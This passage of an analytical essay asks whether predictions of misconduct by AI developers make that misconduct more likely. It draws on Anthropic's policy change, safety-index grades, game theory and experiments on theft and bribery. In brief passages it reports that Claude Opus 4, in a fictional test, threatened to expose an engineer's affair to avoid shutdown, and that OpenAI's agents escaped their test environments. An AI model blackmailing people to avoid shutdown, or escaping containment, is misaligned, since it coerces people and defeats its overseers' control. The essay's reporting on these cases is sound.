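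Karnofsky put the old policy's design flaws first. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next danger thresholds within two years. Once they did, the old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed theft, and he saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without stopping development, perhaps for years, or slowing it to a similar degree. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgements.

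If technical difficulty were the only reason Anthropic changed the policy, it would have done so even if every rival had been careful. That explanation fits its decision to keep the protections it already had and drop those it didn't know how to achieve. But Anthropic also promised to delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead. If it had objected only to impossible requirements, it would have had no reason to accept them when it was ahead, so rivals must have mattered too. This inference is weaker if the promise mattered little to Anthropic, and Karnofsky thought that the commitments about competitors had little upside or downside as written.

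A lack of regulation could explain the change if Anthropic had expected governments to make everyone pause and then lost hope. In that case, a law that applied to all developers should lead it to restore the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow development alone without regulation. Karnofsky agreed that political support was weak, but said this was not new and had not prompted the revision. Williams and Freund pointed out that if regulation is the answer, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

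Competition and expected defection are harder to separate. Competition concerns how much Anthropic would lose if it alone paused, and expected defection concerns how likely that is. A greater loss raises the company's trust threshold, and pessimism about rivals lowers its trust, so either can lead it not to pause. Kaplan's remark about competitors who are blazing ahead could refer to both.

The policy's wording fits well with the idea that Anthropic expected rivals to defect, since it acted before any rival had exploited a pause and promised to do more if rivals proved careful. But a company that wanted to avoid the cost of pausing might have written the same thing, because fearing what others will do sounds better than fearing lost money. Gallagher's explanation combines all of these pressures. She argued that the old policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic, not because its requirements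 were wrong.

Karnofsky also rejected the idea that Anthropic was betraying its partners in a prisoner's dilemma. He thought that some companies close behind the leaders would see any unilateral pause as an opportunity, and he didn't regard the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. This is in tension with the policy he helped to write, in which Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If he is right about those companies, what they expect of Anthropic wouldn't affect how careful they are.

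Given the public record, technical difficulty is therefore unlikely to have been the only cause, but the record doesn't show how much each of the others contributed. They had all been present for years, and the people who made the decision cited several of them. Drafts from the year of internal argument might reveal more, as might Anthropic's reaction if its rivals ever produced strong evidence that they were being careful. Anthropic should then become stricter if it dropped the pledge because it expected them to be careless, but it would be more likely to find fault with the evidence if its real reason was commercial.

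### The July 2026 assessment

The Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned for action against catastrophic AI risk, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. Its outside reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry.

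Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mainly on public policies, research, news reports, company disclosures and a survey that five companies completed. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't respond to the survey. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

In the only company reply that Axios published, Mistral said that the approach penalised developers of open models, whose customers can add the safety controls they need, and that it is also risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. Mistral was objecting to the grades and did not dispute the finding about the four larger companies. Axios noted that the panel included several prominent researchers and advocates who share serious concerns about advanced AI, so a different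 panel might have graded more generously.

A comparison of published policies can show that promises have become weaker, but not that developers have become less careful. The promises also weakened in quite different ways. Anthropic removed its general pledge, whereas OpenAI's 2025 framework still required it to halt development of a model at the "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Distrust among the four companies could explain why they all weakened their promises, but so could the investors, technical problems and lack of regulation they had in common.

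### The case for conditional promises

A safety promise that depends on what rivals do can also make care more likely. In the Stag Hunt described earlier, mutual care is worth 10 to a company, being the only careful company is worth 0, exploiting a careful rival is worth 8 and mutual carelessness is worth 4. If the company thinks its rival has a 50% chance of being careful, it expects 5 from being careful and 6 from being careless. If it can instead wait to see what its rival does, and be careful only if the rival is, it expects 7. The conditional promise protects the company from being the only careful one, so it can make that promise with much less trust in its rival.

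Conditional promises can help even when exploiting a careful rival is worth 12, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. A company then gains by skipping the tests if its rival will be careful whatever happens. But if the rival will be careful only in return for care, skipping the tests leads to mutual carelessness, worth 4, while doing them leads to mutual care, worth 10, so the company has a selfish reason to do them. Many people seem inclined to cooperate if others do, without any calculation, like the conditional cooperators in the public-goods experiment.

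Anthropic defends its commitments on similar grounds. It says they may help avoid an inadvertent "race to the bottom" if other developers also care about safety and can demonstrate it. Karnofsky thought the commitments could become a significant force if every relevant company took the same approach.

The logic depends on each company knowing what the others are doing. Karnofsky acknowledged that it is very hard to know how safe competitors' models are, or even how capable, especially when companies use them only internally. Publishing a safety report doesn't always settle the matter. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, outside critics said that the company had not met its own framework's requirements. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Gallagher noted that no independent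 body resolves such disputes before a release. A rival with a conditional commitment would have had to decide for itself whether OpenAI had complied.

If every company promises to be careful once the others have shown that they are, they can all keep their promises without any of them being careful. A prediction of misconduct could prolong this deadlock by making each company less willing to go first.

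A conditional offer commits a developer to little when the condition is unlikely to be met. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a global system for temporarily suspending the development of the most advanced AI, provided that no competitor used the suspension to get ahead. Daily Sabah reported that this condition was widely seen as nearly impossible to meet soon. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, said that such talk from Anthropic and OpenAI looked like marketing ahead of selling shares to the public.

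Anthropic's promise to copy a competitor's better safeguards avoids much of this difficulty because it requires evidence only about what one competitor has already done. Williams and Freund welcomed it as support for a "race to the top" and encouraged other companies to adopt it. But the promise applies only to safeguards that cost Anthropic no more than they cost the competitor, and it doesn't require Anthropic to delay a release.

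## When careful conduct earns no credit

A developer that keeps its promises whatever its rivals do may still hope that customers will prefer it, good engineers will want to work there, and regulators will supervise it more lightly. But these people can rarely see how careful a developer is, so they judge it by imperfect evidence and by what they already believe. If years of predictions have convinced them that every developer misbehaves, good conduct may change too few minds to justify what the developer gives up for it.

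### What passing an audit is worth

Suppose an outside auditor examines a developer's safety work. A careful developer passes 90% of the time and a careless one 30% of the time. Let m be the probability that observers give to the developer being careful before they see the result. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives their belief afterwards:

- after a pass: 0.9m / (0.9m + 0.3(1 − m))
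- after a fail: 0.1m / (0.1m + 0.7(1 − m))

If m is 0.5, a pass raises the belief to 0.45/0.60, or 0.75, and a fail lowers it to 0.05/0.40, or 0.125. A careful developer's expected standing is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.125, or about 0.69. A careless developer's is 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.125, or about 0.31. Being careful therefore raises expected standing by about 0.38.

If m is only 0.05, a pass raises observers' belief that the developer was careful to 0.045/0.33, or 0.136, so they still think it was probably careless and got lucky. A fail lowers the belief to 0.005/0.67, or 0.007. Expected standing is then about 0.123 for a careful developer and 0.046 for a careless one, so being careful gains only about 0.08.

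Very high trust weakens the incentive too, because observers who are sure that a company is careful will excuse a failure.

| Belief before the audit | After a pass | After a fail | Gain from being careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 1% | 0.08 |
| 50% | 75% | 12.5% | 0.38 |
| 95% | 98% | 73% | 0.15 |
| 99% | 99.7% | 93% | 0.04 |

Suppose full public trust is worth $1 billion more to a company than no trust, and being careful costs $200 million. If trust starts at 50%, being careful improves the company's reputation by about $375 million, which is more than it costs. If trust starts at 5% or 95%, the gain is smaller than the cost. A prediction of misconduct that lowers trust from 50% to 5% would therefore make this company careless, but one that lowers a complacent public's trust from 95% to 50% would make it careful.

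The loss of credit also affects the game between rivals, because public approval is part of what a company gains by being safe. In the Stag Hunt with a trust threshold of two thirds, lowering both safe payoffs (a and b) by one unit raises the threshold to five sixths. A company could then give up on safety even if it trusted its rivals as much as before.

A single audit leaves out rewards that come later. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) models a company that can invest in the quality of its products, and defines its reputation as the market's belief about that quality. The incentive to invest depends on what sort of news reaches customers. It is strongest for a company with a poor reputation if customers learn mainly from breakthroughs that only a good company could produce. If they learn mainly from breakdowns, the incentive is strongest for a company with a good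 reputation, and one with a poor reputation may stop investing. The paper cites a study of eBay in which sellers who received negative feedback became more likely to receive more of it and to leave the site.

News about AI safety seems closer to the breakdown case. Newspapers report accidents and broken promises, but not the accidents that careful tests prevented. That makes pessimism more dangerous than it would be in an industry where good work is easy to see.

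### When low expectations confirm themselves

Economists have also asked when a pessimistic belief can produce the conduct that justifies it. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, studied employers who decide which workers to put in better jobs. Workers can do those jobs only if they have invested in acquiring a skill. Employers can't see whether a worker has the skill, but they can see a test score and which of two groups the worker belongs to.

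An employer who thinks few members of a group are skilled demands a higher score from them than from members of another group. Acquiring the skill then does less to improve their chances, so fewer of them acquire it, and the employer turns out to be right. This can happen even if both groups began with the same abilities and found the skill equally hard to acquire.

In symbols, let π be the share of a group that employers believe to be skilled, and s*(π) the score they demand as a result. A worker gains w from a better job. If F_u(s) and F_q(s) are the chances that an unskilled and a skilled worker score below s, the expected benefit of acquiring the skill is w(F_u(s) − F_q(s)). Let G(c) be the share of workers who could acquire it at a cost of c or less. A belief confirms itself if

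π = G(w(F_u(s) − F_q(s))), where s = s*(π)

This is a fixed point like those of the published forecasts, except that a belief about a group replaces the forecast. When several values of π satisfy the equation, employers can hold different but equally accurate beliefs about two groups that started out the same. The benefit disappears when the required score is so high that nobody reaches it or so low that everybody does.

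The same thing can happen with the audit. Suppose a government awards a contract to a developer only if it thinks the developer is at least 50% likely to be careful. If the government initially puts that probability below 25%, even a passed audit won't raise it to 50%. If it starts above 87.5%, the developer wins the contract even after failing. Being careful helps the developer only between those figures, where it raises the chance of winning from 30% to 90%.

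Now suppose that care would cost half of all developers less than 60% of the contract's value, and the other half more. If the government believes half of developers are careful, half will be. If it believes none are, that belief will also be accurate, because care can't win developers anything. A prediction that lowered the government's belief from 50% to 40% would change nothing, but one that lowered it from 30% to 20% would remove the whole reward for care.

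Coate and Loury noted that no single employer in their model can break the pattern, because workers don't know which employer they will meet. They also warned against attributing the resulting difference between the groups to workers' inherent limitations. Critics could similarly mistake developers' carelessness for part of their character, when some of it comes from the lack of any reward for care.

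### Inheriting a bad name

Coate and Loury's model has no history. Tirole (1993) added one in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* to explain why corruption persists. Some people in his model are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists who cheat if they gain from it. In each period, everyone meets a new partner, who decides whether to trust them with valuable work. The partner may discover that the person they meet has cheated before, but can't tell how long someone with a clean record has been around.

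When most people are honest, partners trust anyone with a clean record, so opportunists have a reason to keep theirs clean. When most people cheat, partners suspect that a clean record only means they haven't found the evidence. Honesty then earns little trust, so opportunists cheat. Under some conditions, either outcome can last.

Tirole then imagined a single period in which cheating is so profitable that all the opportunists do it. In an example that applies his formula to invented figures, 20% of people are always honest, 10% always cheat and 70% are opportunists. One person in ten leaves each period and a newcomer replaces them, and partners discover a cheat's past half the time. Before the scandal, someone with a clean record is 94% likely to behave honestly. In the period after it, that likelihood falls to 42%, even if every new opportunist behaves honestly. It rises to 50%, 56% and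 61% in the next three periods.

If partners require 60%, newcomers wait at least three periods before anyone trusts them, although they had no part in the scandal. The opportunists among them cheat too if cheating during the wait is worth more to them than being trusted afterwards. The next newcomers then face the same suspicion, and corruption can continue long after everyone responsible for the scandal has left. A short crackdown can fail because it ends before this suspicion has faded. In the published version, *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), Tirole also derived the conditions under which a group can rebuild its reputation.

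### Few, named and watched separately

Both models assume that outsiders can't directly see how careful each member of a group is, which is true of AI developers. But the models describe large populations of interchangeable members, whereas there are only a handful of leading AI developers, and customers know them by name. Customers can also find out when each company started, so they needn't suspect a new one of taking part in a scandal that happened before it existed. Tirole himself noted that a group's reputation would play no role if everyone could perfectly observe each member's conduct.

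Experts, at least, distinguish between AI developers, so a company isn't stuck with the reputation of its industry among them. The AI Safety Index grades each company separately, and Axios reported that in the July 2026 edition Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

A developer can choose a harder audit, whereas workers in Coate and Loury's model can't choose their test. If careful companies passed 95% of the time and careless ones 5%, being careful would gain a company 0.45 in standing even if observers initially saw only a 5% chance that it was careful. That is more than it would gain from the weaker audit if they started at 50%. This works only if observers trust the auditor, and predictions that companies will capture their auditors could undermine that trust too. A government also has more power than the employers in the model, because it could announce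 by itself that it will reward any developer that passes a strict test.

Even when companies are few and famous, one company's scandal can still hurt the others. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) estimated that after the 2015 Volkswagen emissions scandal, buyers valued other German carmakers' vehicles at $2,057 less on average, and that those carmakers' annual sales fell by 34.6%. Buyers were reacting to a proven fraud, which is much stronger evidence than a forecast, and a fall in sales doesn't show that the other carmakers then took less care. But if a scandal at one famous company can reduce its competitors' sales that much, predictions about "AI companies" in general could plausibly hurt a careful developer too.

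### Who stays and who leaves

A bad reputation can also change who works at a company. Suppose a developer's safety team has 100 people, of whom 60 would object to releasing a model before finishing its tests. Bleak forecasts persuade 20 of those 60 to leave, and everyone else stays. If half of the 20 replacements would object, the team has 50 objectors. If careful people no longer apply, it has 40. Either way, the forecasts have made misconduct easier without changing anyone's view of what is right.

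Several people have left OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future systems, said in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026. His letter gave no specific reason but described how hard it was to "truly let our values govern our actions". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its plans for advertising. That October, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, wrote in an essay that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

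These people mostly described what they had seen at work, so their accounts suggest that careless conduct, rather than published predictions, drives careful people away. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he had lost trust in its leaders' ability to manage superintelligent systems. That is closer to a prediction, but he formed it while working there. Forecasts probably matter more to people who have never worked at a developer, because they have less other information. If a forecast persuades them not to apply, there is usually no public record of their reason.

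A list of well-known resignations also can't show whether careful people leave faster than others, or who replaces them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) advised OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity", which suggests that the departures did some harm. But a smaller safety team isn't necessarily a less careful one, and worried people don't always leave. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, important staff still at the company publicly endorsed his view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

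Departures can also do good. Someone who gives up a well-paid job to warn the public is more believable than a commentator with nothing at stake, and may know things that outsiders don't. After Robinson resigned, OpenAI said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. But its agents had escaped their test environments that summer, so it may have made these changes even without the resignation.

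Leaving a company is most useful if the person can then speak publicly. Kokotajlo refused to sign an exit agreement that would have restricted what he could say. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy but undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. When a company can silence the people who leave, it loses their caution and the public learns nothing from their departure.

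Some critics think careful people shouldn't work for these companies. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that talented recruits help a developer scale up its technology, and that the developer can use their safety work to look responsible and avoid stricter rules. If so, losing them might reduce the danger even if it made the company less careful. People who leave can also start a competitor. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI citing concerns about its governance, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, and their company now has the highest grade in the AI Safety Index, but they also added another company to the race.

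### The penalty for openness

Developers sometimes complain that critics are hardest on the companies that reveal the most. In May 2025 Anthropic published a 120-page safety report on its model Claude Opus 4. In one test set at a fictional company, the model often threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. Headlines about blackmail followed, and some people said the results made them distrust Anthropic. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, thought the backlash would probably make other companies less forthcoming.

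The reaction may have been a mistake even by the critics' standards. Suppose careful developers look hard for faults and publish one with 60% of their releases, while careless developers publish one with 20%. If the public initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is careful, a release with a published fault should raise that to 75%, and a release without one should lower it to 33%. If people instead treat every published fault as a sign of carelessness, a developer will have a better reputation if it doesn't look for faults.

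Goldman's examples don't show that the backlash against Anthropic made other developers more secretive. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in April 2025, and Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late, but both did so before the backlash. Withholding or delaying reports didn't protect those companies from criticism either. An Anthropic manager told Goldman that the company published its standards to press other developers to improve.

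The usual reply to the complaint is that companies that promise more should be held to a higher standard. A company's promises can win it customers, staff and the benefit of the doubt from regulators, and if the company breaks those promises, all of these people have relied on something false. A company that publishes a lot may also not be open about everything. *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers try to control what outside evaluators examine and how readers interpret the results, and that the stakes are too high for leniency. Coate and Loury's work gives the reply some support. They found that making it easier for members of a distrusted group to succeed can reduce their incentive to acquire skills, so employers' low opinion of them persists.

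But critics who check only whether companies keep their promises give companies a reason to promise less. The definition of misconduct used here has the same bias, because a developer with no safety commitments can't break any. The AI Safety Index partly avoids this by also grading what companies fail to do or disclose. Its reviewers gave Anthropic the highest grade a few months after it dropped its pledge to pause, and they gave failing grades to three of the four companies that hadn't answered their survey. Yet the Axios headline was about companies retreating from their pledges, a criticism that can't apply to companies that never made any.

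## Being told that everyone misbehaves

Predictions of misconduct might also influence developers' staff directly, by changing what seems normal to them. An engineer who reads every year that AI companies will cut corners may come to see cutting corners as an ordinary part of the job. This could happen even if every article condemned the practice, and even if the engineer had no competitors or reputation to worry about.

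This idea depends on a distinction that *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) drew using experiments on littering. A descriptive norm is a belief about what most people in one's position do, and an injunctive norm is a belief about what most people approve or disapprove of. The two can conflict, and whichever one people are paying attention to influences them more. An article that says AI companies will break their promises and should be ashamed invokes both.

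### Theft in the Petrified Forest

The best-known test of the idea took place in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where signs said the park was losing 14 tons of fossilised wood a year to theft, "mostly a small piece at a time". Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, suspected that signs like this gave visitors the impression that stealing was common. Over five weekends, they laid out 20 pieces of wood along each of three paths, put one of four signs at the start, and counted the missing pieces two hours later. The 2,655 visitors who took part did not know they were being studied.

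| Message on the sign | Norm | Share of pieces stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Many past visitors have removed wood, changing the forest | Descriptive | 7.92% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | Descriptive | 5.00% |
| Please leave the wood in the park | Injunctive | 5.33% |
| Please don't remove the wood from the park | Injunctive | 1.67% |

Visitors stole nearly five times as often after reading that many others had stolen as after reading a plain request not to, but much of that gap may reflect how well the request worked. The top two rows give opposite accounts of what other visitors do, so comparing them is the best test of the descriptive norm. The difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.166). Every path had a sign, so the experiment can't show whether the top sign caused any theft or just prevented less of it than the others did. The analysis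 also counted each piece of wood separately, although one visitor may have taken several, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

Fewer than 5% of visitors stole anything. The park's figure of 14 tons was accurate, but it made theft sound common because the park had about a million visitors a year. Coverage of AI companies could mislead in the same way. An accurate list of ten broken promises may give the wrong impression if the companies kept a hundred others.

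The park kept its old signs because visitors had told rangers that hearing about the thefts would make them less likely to steal, and the managers trusted those statements more than the experiment's results. People may be poor judges of what influences them, so an AI engineer's sincere statement that gloomy articles don't affect their work isn't strong evidence either.

Learning what others do can also improve the conduct of people who behave worse than average. In a Californian experiment on household electricity, heavy users cut back when they learned how much their neighbours used, while light users began to use more. Adding a smiling face to the light users' message, to show approval, prevented the increase. If developers respond similarly, a claim that most of them skip some tests might lead careful developers to test less and embarrass the worst into testing more.

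### Messages about bribery

Corruption is a closer parallel to developer misconduct than souvenir-hunting. People who pay bribes usually know that they are breaking a rule, and whether a bribe is worthwhile often depends on what others do. In *Corruption as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Corbacho, Gingerich and colleagues (2016) interviewed 4,200 adults in and around San José, Costa Rica. They showed a random third of them a flyer reporting that the share of Costa Ricans who had witnessed corruption had risen from 16% to 24% in five years. Another third saw a flyer about how few armed assaults led to prison, and the rest saw no flyer. Everyone then answered a question about whether they would bribe a police officer to avoid a traffic ticket.

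Because people may lie about bribery, the researchers first asked the question in disguise. Respondents read two statements, one that they would pay the bribe and one that their mother was born in October, November or December. They said only whether exactly one of the statements was true, so the interviewer couldn't tell who was willing to bribe. But the researchers knew that about 26.4% of mothers were born in those months, so they could work out the proportion. If w is the share of people willing to bribe, the share who answer "both or neither" is

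0.264w + 0.736(1 − w)

This method protects respondents but makes the estimates less precise. An estimated 21% of people who saw no flyer were willing, compared with 27% of those who saw the corruption flyer, and the difference was not significant. A difference of that size changes the share who answer "both or neither" only from about 64% to about 61%.

Corbacho and colleagues therefore combined these answers with those to a direct question at the end of the interview. They estimated that 35% of people who had seen the corruption flyer would pay the bribe, compared with 27% of those who had seen nothing. The eight-point difference had a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 15 points. When they assumed that people in all three groups were equally likely to lie or refuse to answer the direct question, the difference fell to four or five points. The flyer about assaults had no significant effect,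 so bad news about the state was not enough by itself to make people more willing to pay.

The respondents only said what they would do; none of them actually paid a bribe. The flyer may also have made bribery seem safer rather than more acceptable. A driver who offers money to an honest officer risks a second penalty, and that risk seems lower if corruption is spreading. An AI company that skips its own tests doesn't need a corrupt partner, so news of misconduct elsewhere wouldn't make skipping them seem safer in this way.

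Cheeseman and Peiffer (2021), in *The Curse of Good Intentions*, measured what people did with real money. In a survey in Lagos, Nigeria, they read participants one of five short messages about corruption, or none, and 1,200 of the participants then played a game. Each believed that they and a stranger had $5 each. They could keep their $5, or pay a $1.50 bribe to receive the stranger's money too, leaving them with $8.50 and the stranger with nothing. (There was no stranger, as the researchers explained afterwards.)

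Among participants who received no message, 41% paid the bribe. A message that corruption was widespread raised the probability of paying by 13 percentage points (p = 0.013), and a message about religious leaders condemning corruption raised it by 10 points (p = 0.046). The other three messages, about the state government's successes, local action and stolen taxes, had no significant effect. A strict correction for testing five messages would require p < 0.01, which none of the results meets.

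The messages didn't measurably change how common people thought corruption was. Cheeseman and Peiffer think that they brought an existing belief to mind, which suggests that an article could affect readers even if it only repeats what they already believe. In their analysis, the harmful effects occurred only among "pessimistic perceivers", who already thought corruption was very widespread. In this group, the probability of bribing rose by about 20 percentage points after the message about widespread corruption, and by about as much after the religious one. If AI staff reacted in the same way, even an article about efforts to make developers more careful could remind cynical readers how common they think misconduct is.

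*Replicating Backfire Effects in Anti-Corruption Messaging* (Bergeron-Boutin, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the data. The average effects changed by no more than one percentage point under other methods, though the religious message's effect was sometimes no longer significant. The result about pessimists was much less secure. Cheeseman and Peiffer had measured pessimism after participants heard the messages, which can bias such comparisons. The population was also so pessimistic that, when they divided it into two groups, somebody could call corruption among officials "very common" and still count as a non-pessimist. The results for pessimists became unreliable when the reanalysis moved the dividing line.

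Aaron Erlich, one of the replicators, also co-wrote the main study that disagrees with the Lagos findings. That study, *Can Norm-Based Information Campaigns Reduce Corruption?* (Erlich and Gans-Morse, 2023), reports three preregistered experiments in Ukraine, with 6,926 people in a national survey, 695 students at a law academy, and 7,901 people recruited through Facebook. The flyers contained true but selective statistics, a call to keep fighting corruption, or both. One graph showed the share of citizens paying bribes rising from 21% to 37%, and another, drawn from different surveys and years, showed it falling from 41% to 27%.

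There was no sign that any flyer made people more willing to bribe. This includes the graph of rising corruption shown on its own in the Facebook experiment. Of all the messages, that graph was the closest to a prediction, because a reader who sees a rising line may expect it to keep rising. The call to fight corruption reduced willingness to bribe slightly and briefly. Combining the call with the graph of falling corruption reduced it more and for longer, but only among the minority who believed the graph.

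Another large trial in Ukraine also found no harm. In *The Word Is Not Enough*, Gorodnichenko and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 7,000 people and found that telling them the scale of corruption had no significant effects. Most respondents already thought corruption was widespread, although far fewer had encountered it themselves.

Corbacho and colleagues predicted that such messages would do little where opinions were settled, and chose Costa Rica partly because scandals had put its reputation for honesty in doubt. Their prediction would explain why the message had no detectable effect in Ukraine, but not why bribery rose in Lagos, where nearly nine in ten people already thought corruption among officials was common. The Lagos result could be partly due to chance, or a game played for money could measure something that questions about intentions do not. On present evidence, telling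 people that misconduct is common sometimes increases it by several percentage points and often has no detectable effect.

Telling people that misconduct is declining may work better than telling them it is widespread. For *Social norms of corruption in the field*, Köbis, Troost and colleagues (2019) put up posters in a South African town saying that bribery was falling. People who played a bribery game while the posters were up paid fewer bribes, but the researchers couldn't randomly assign residents to see the posters, so something else may explain part of the difference. Later papers also disagree about what the study found. Cheeseman and Peiffer cite it as finding no effect on willingness to bribe, while Erlich and Gans-Morse cite it as finding a reduction, which matches its subtitle.

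### Theories that teach selfishness

The management scholars Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton (2005) argued in *Economics Language and Assumptions* that the economic assumption of self-interest can produce the self-interest it describes. They proposed that this happens through institutional design, norms and language.

The argument about institutions is the most concrete. A company's owners might assume that managers care only about money, and so pay them large bonuses for meeting release dates and nothing for finding faults. Managers who delay a release to fix a fault would then lose money, and those willing to do so anyway might leave. The company would end up full of managers who chase release dates, as the owners assumed. The remark that treating AI companies as profit-driven "can be self-fulfilling" is a similar argument. A prediction of misconduct can work this way only if somebody who sets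 pay or rules believes it.

People who think self-interest is the normal motive may feel foolish acting on any other, or may invent a selfish reason for a generous act. Describing a decision as a business matter can also make some considerations seem out of place, much as calling a game the Wall Street Game made students less cooperative.

Felin and Foss (2009) replied, in *Social Reality, the Boundaries of Self-Fulfilling Prophecy, and Economics*, that human nature and the rest of reality limit how far a false theory can make itself true. One disputed example was the Black-Scholes formula for pricing share options, published in 1973, because market prices moved closer to it as traders began to use it. But traders had reason to adopt the formula because it already captured something about what options were worth, and after the stock market crash of 1987, prices moved away from it again even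 though it was well known.

The two positions are compatible. In a Stag Hunt, a pessimistic theory could determine whether developers end up careful or careless. But where carelessness never benefits a company, one that believed the theory would lose business to one that didn't.

Economics students can be used to test the effect because they spend years learning models of selfish people. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, had students play a Prisoner's Dilemma for money. Economics students defected about 60% of the time and other students 39%. The researchers also questioned students at the start and end of a term about situations such as finding an envelope of cash with the owner's address on it. Students whose lecturer specialised in game theory became more cynical in their answers than students taking astronomy.

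Economics lectures may not have caused the gap in the games, since selfish people may be more likely to choose economics. The gap also doesn't always appear outside the laboratory. For *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?* (1996), Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen left addressed envelopes containing $10 in university classrooms. Students in economics classes returned 56% of them, compared with 31% in other classes.

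Later researchers followed students over time to separate the effects of economics teaching from differences in who chose to study it. *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (Frey and Meier, 2003) examined donations at the University of Zurich, where students decide each semester whether to give to two charitable funds. It found that differences in giving between fields of study came mainly from who enrolled in them. *Selection or Indoctrination* (Bauman and Rose, 2011) also attributed economics majors' lower donations to selection, but found signs that economics classes reduced giving among students majoring in other subjects. *Does Economics Make You Selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2021) tested students before and after four intermediate microeconomics courses and compared the changes with those in students who took none. It found no discernible effect on selfishness,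 or on how selfish students thought other people were.

A semester of lectures is much more exposure than a newspaper article, so these results are evidence against the idea that reading about selfish companies makes engineers selfish. They aren't decisive, because students on an intermediate course have already taken an introductory one, which may have already made them more selfish. Assuming self-interest to simplify a model is also different from predicting that a particular firm will deceive the public.

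### Distrust as an insult

People who feel distrusted may also behave worse out of resentment, regardless of how they think others behave. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested this with a two-player game. The agent had 120 points and could give some to the principal, who received two points for each one given. The principal could either leave the choice to the agent or require the agent to give at least a minimum number.

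When the minimum was 10 points, agents who faced it gave 17.5 on average, while agents who had a free choice gave 23. Many agents said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. A principal who imposed the minimum because they assumed agents would be selfish would have received less, and could have taken this as proof that the agents were selfish.

Repetitions of the experiment have produced weaker results. *Hidden Costs of Control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2012) reports four repetitions with 476 participants. Agents sometimes responded badly to control, but the effect was mostly small, and the results largely conflicted with Falk and Kosfeld's. *Legitimacy of Control* (Schnedler and Vadovic, 2011) found that agents reacted less badly if the control wasn't aimed at one particular agent, or if it protected something the principal already owned.

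A journalist who predicts misconduct can't impose a minimum on anyone, and an AI company doesn't decide how much to test as a favour to the journalist. Still, the prediction could plausibly cause some resentment. An engineer who has spent months on safety tests and then reads that the company will ignore the results may wonder why they bothered. Others may work harder to prove the journalist wrong. Even if insulted people do behave worse, the prediction would weaken testing only if it reached someone who took it personally and had some control over the tests.

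### From a flyer to a boardroom

Most of these experiments tested individuals, but several people usually decide whether to release an AI model, and how they reach a decision can strengthen or weaken a message's effect. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of five executives has a 41% chance of voting to skip a test, and that a message raises this to 54%, the same increase as the message about widespread corruption produced in Lagos. If they vote independently and the majority wins, the probability of skipping the test rises from 33% to 57%, almost twice the increase for each person. If any one of them can veto skipping the test, the probability rises from about 1% to 5%.

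Real executives also discuss the decision and listen to the chief executive, so their votes aren't independent. In *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, a review of experiments, Charness and Sutter (2012) concluded that groups generally follow their material interests more closely than individuals do. If that holds for company boards, norms may matter less to them than money.

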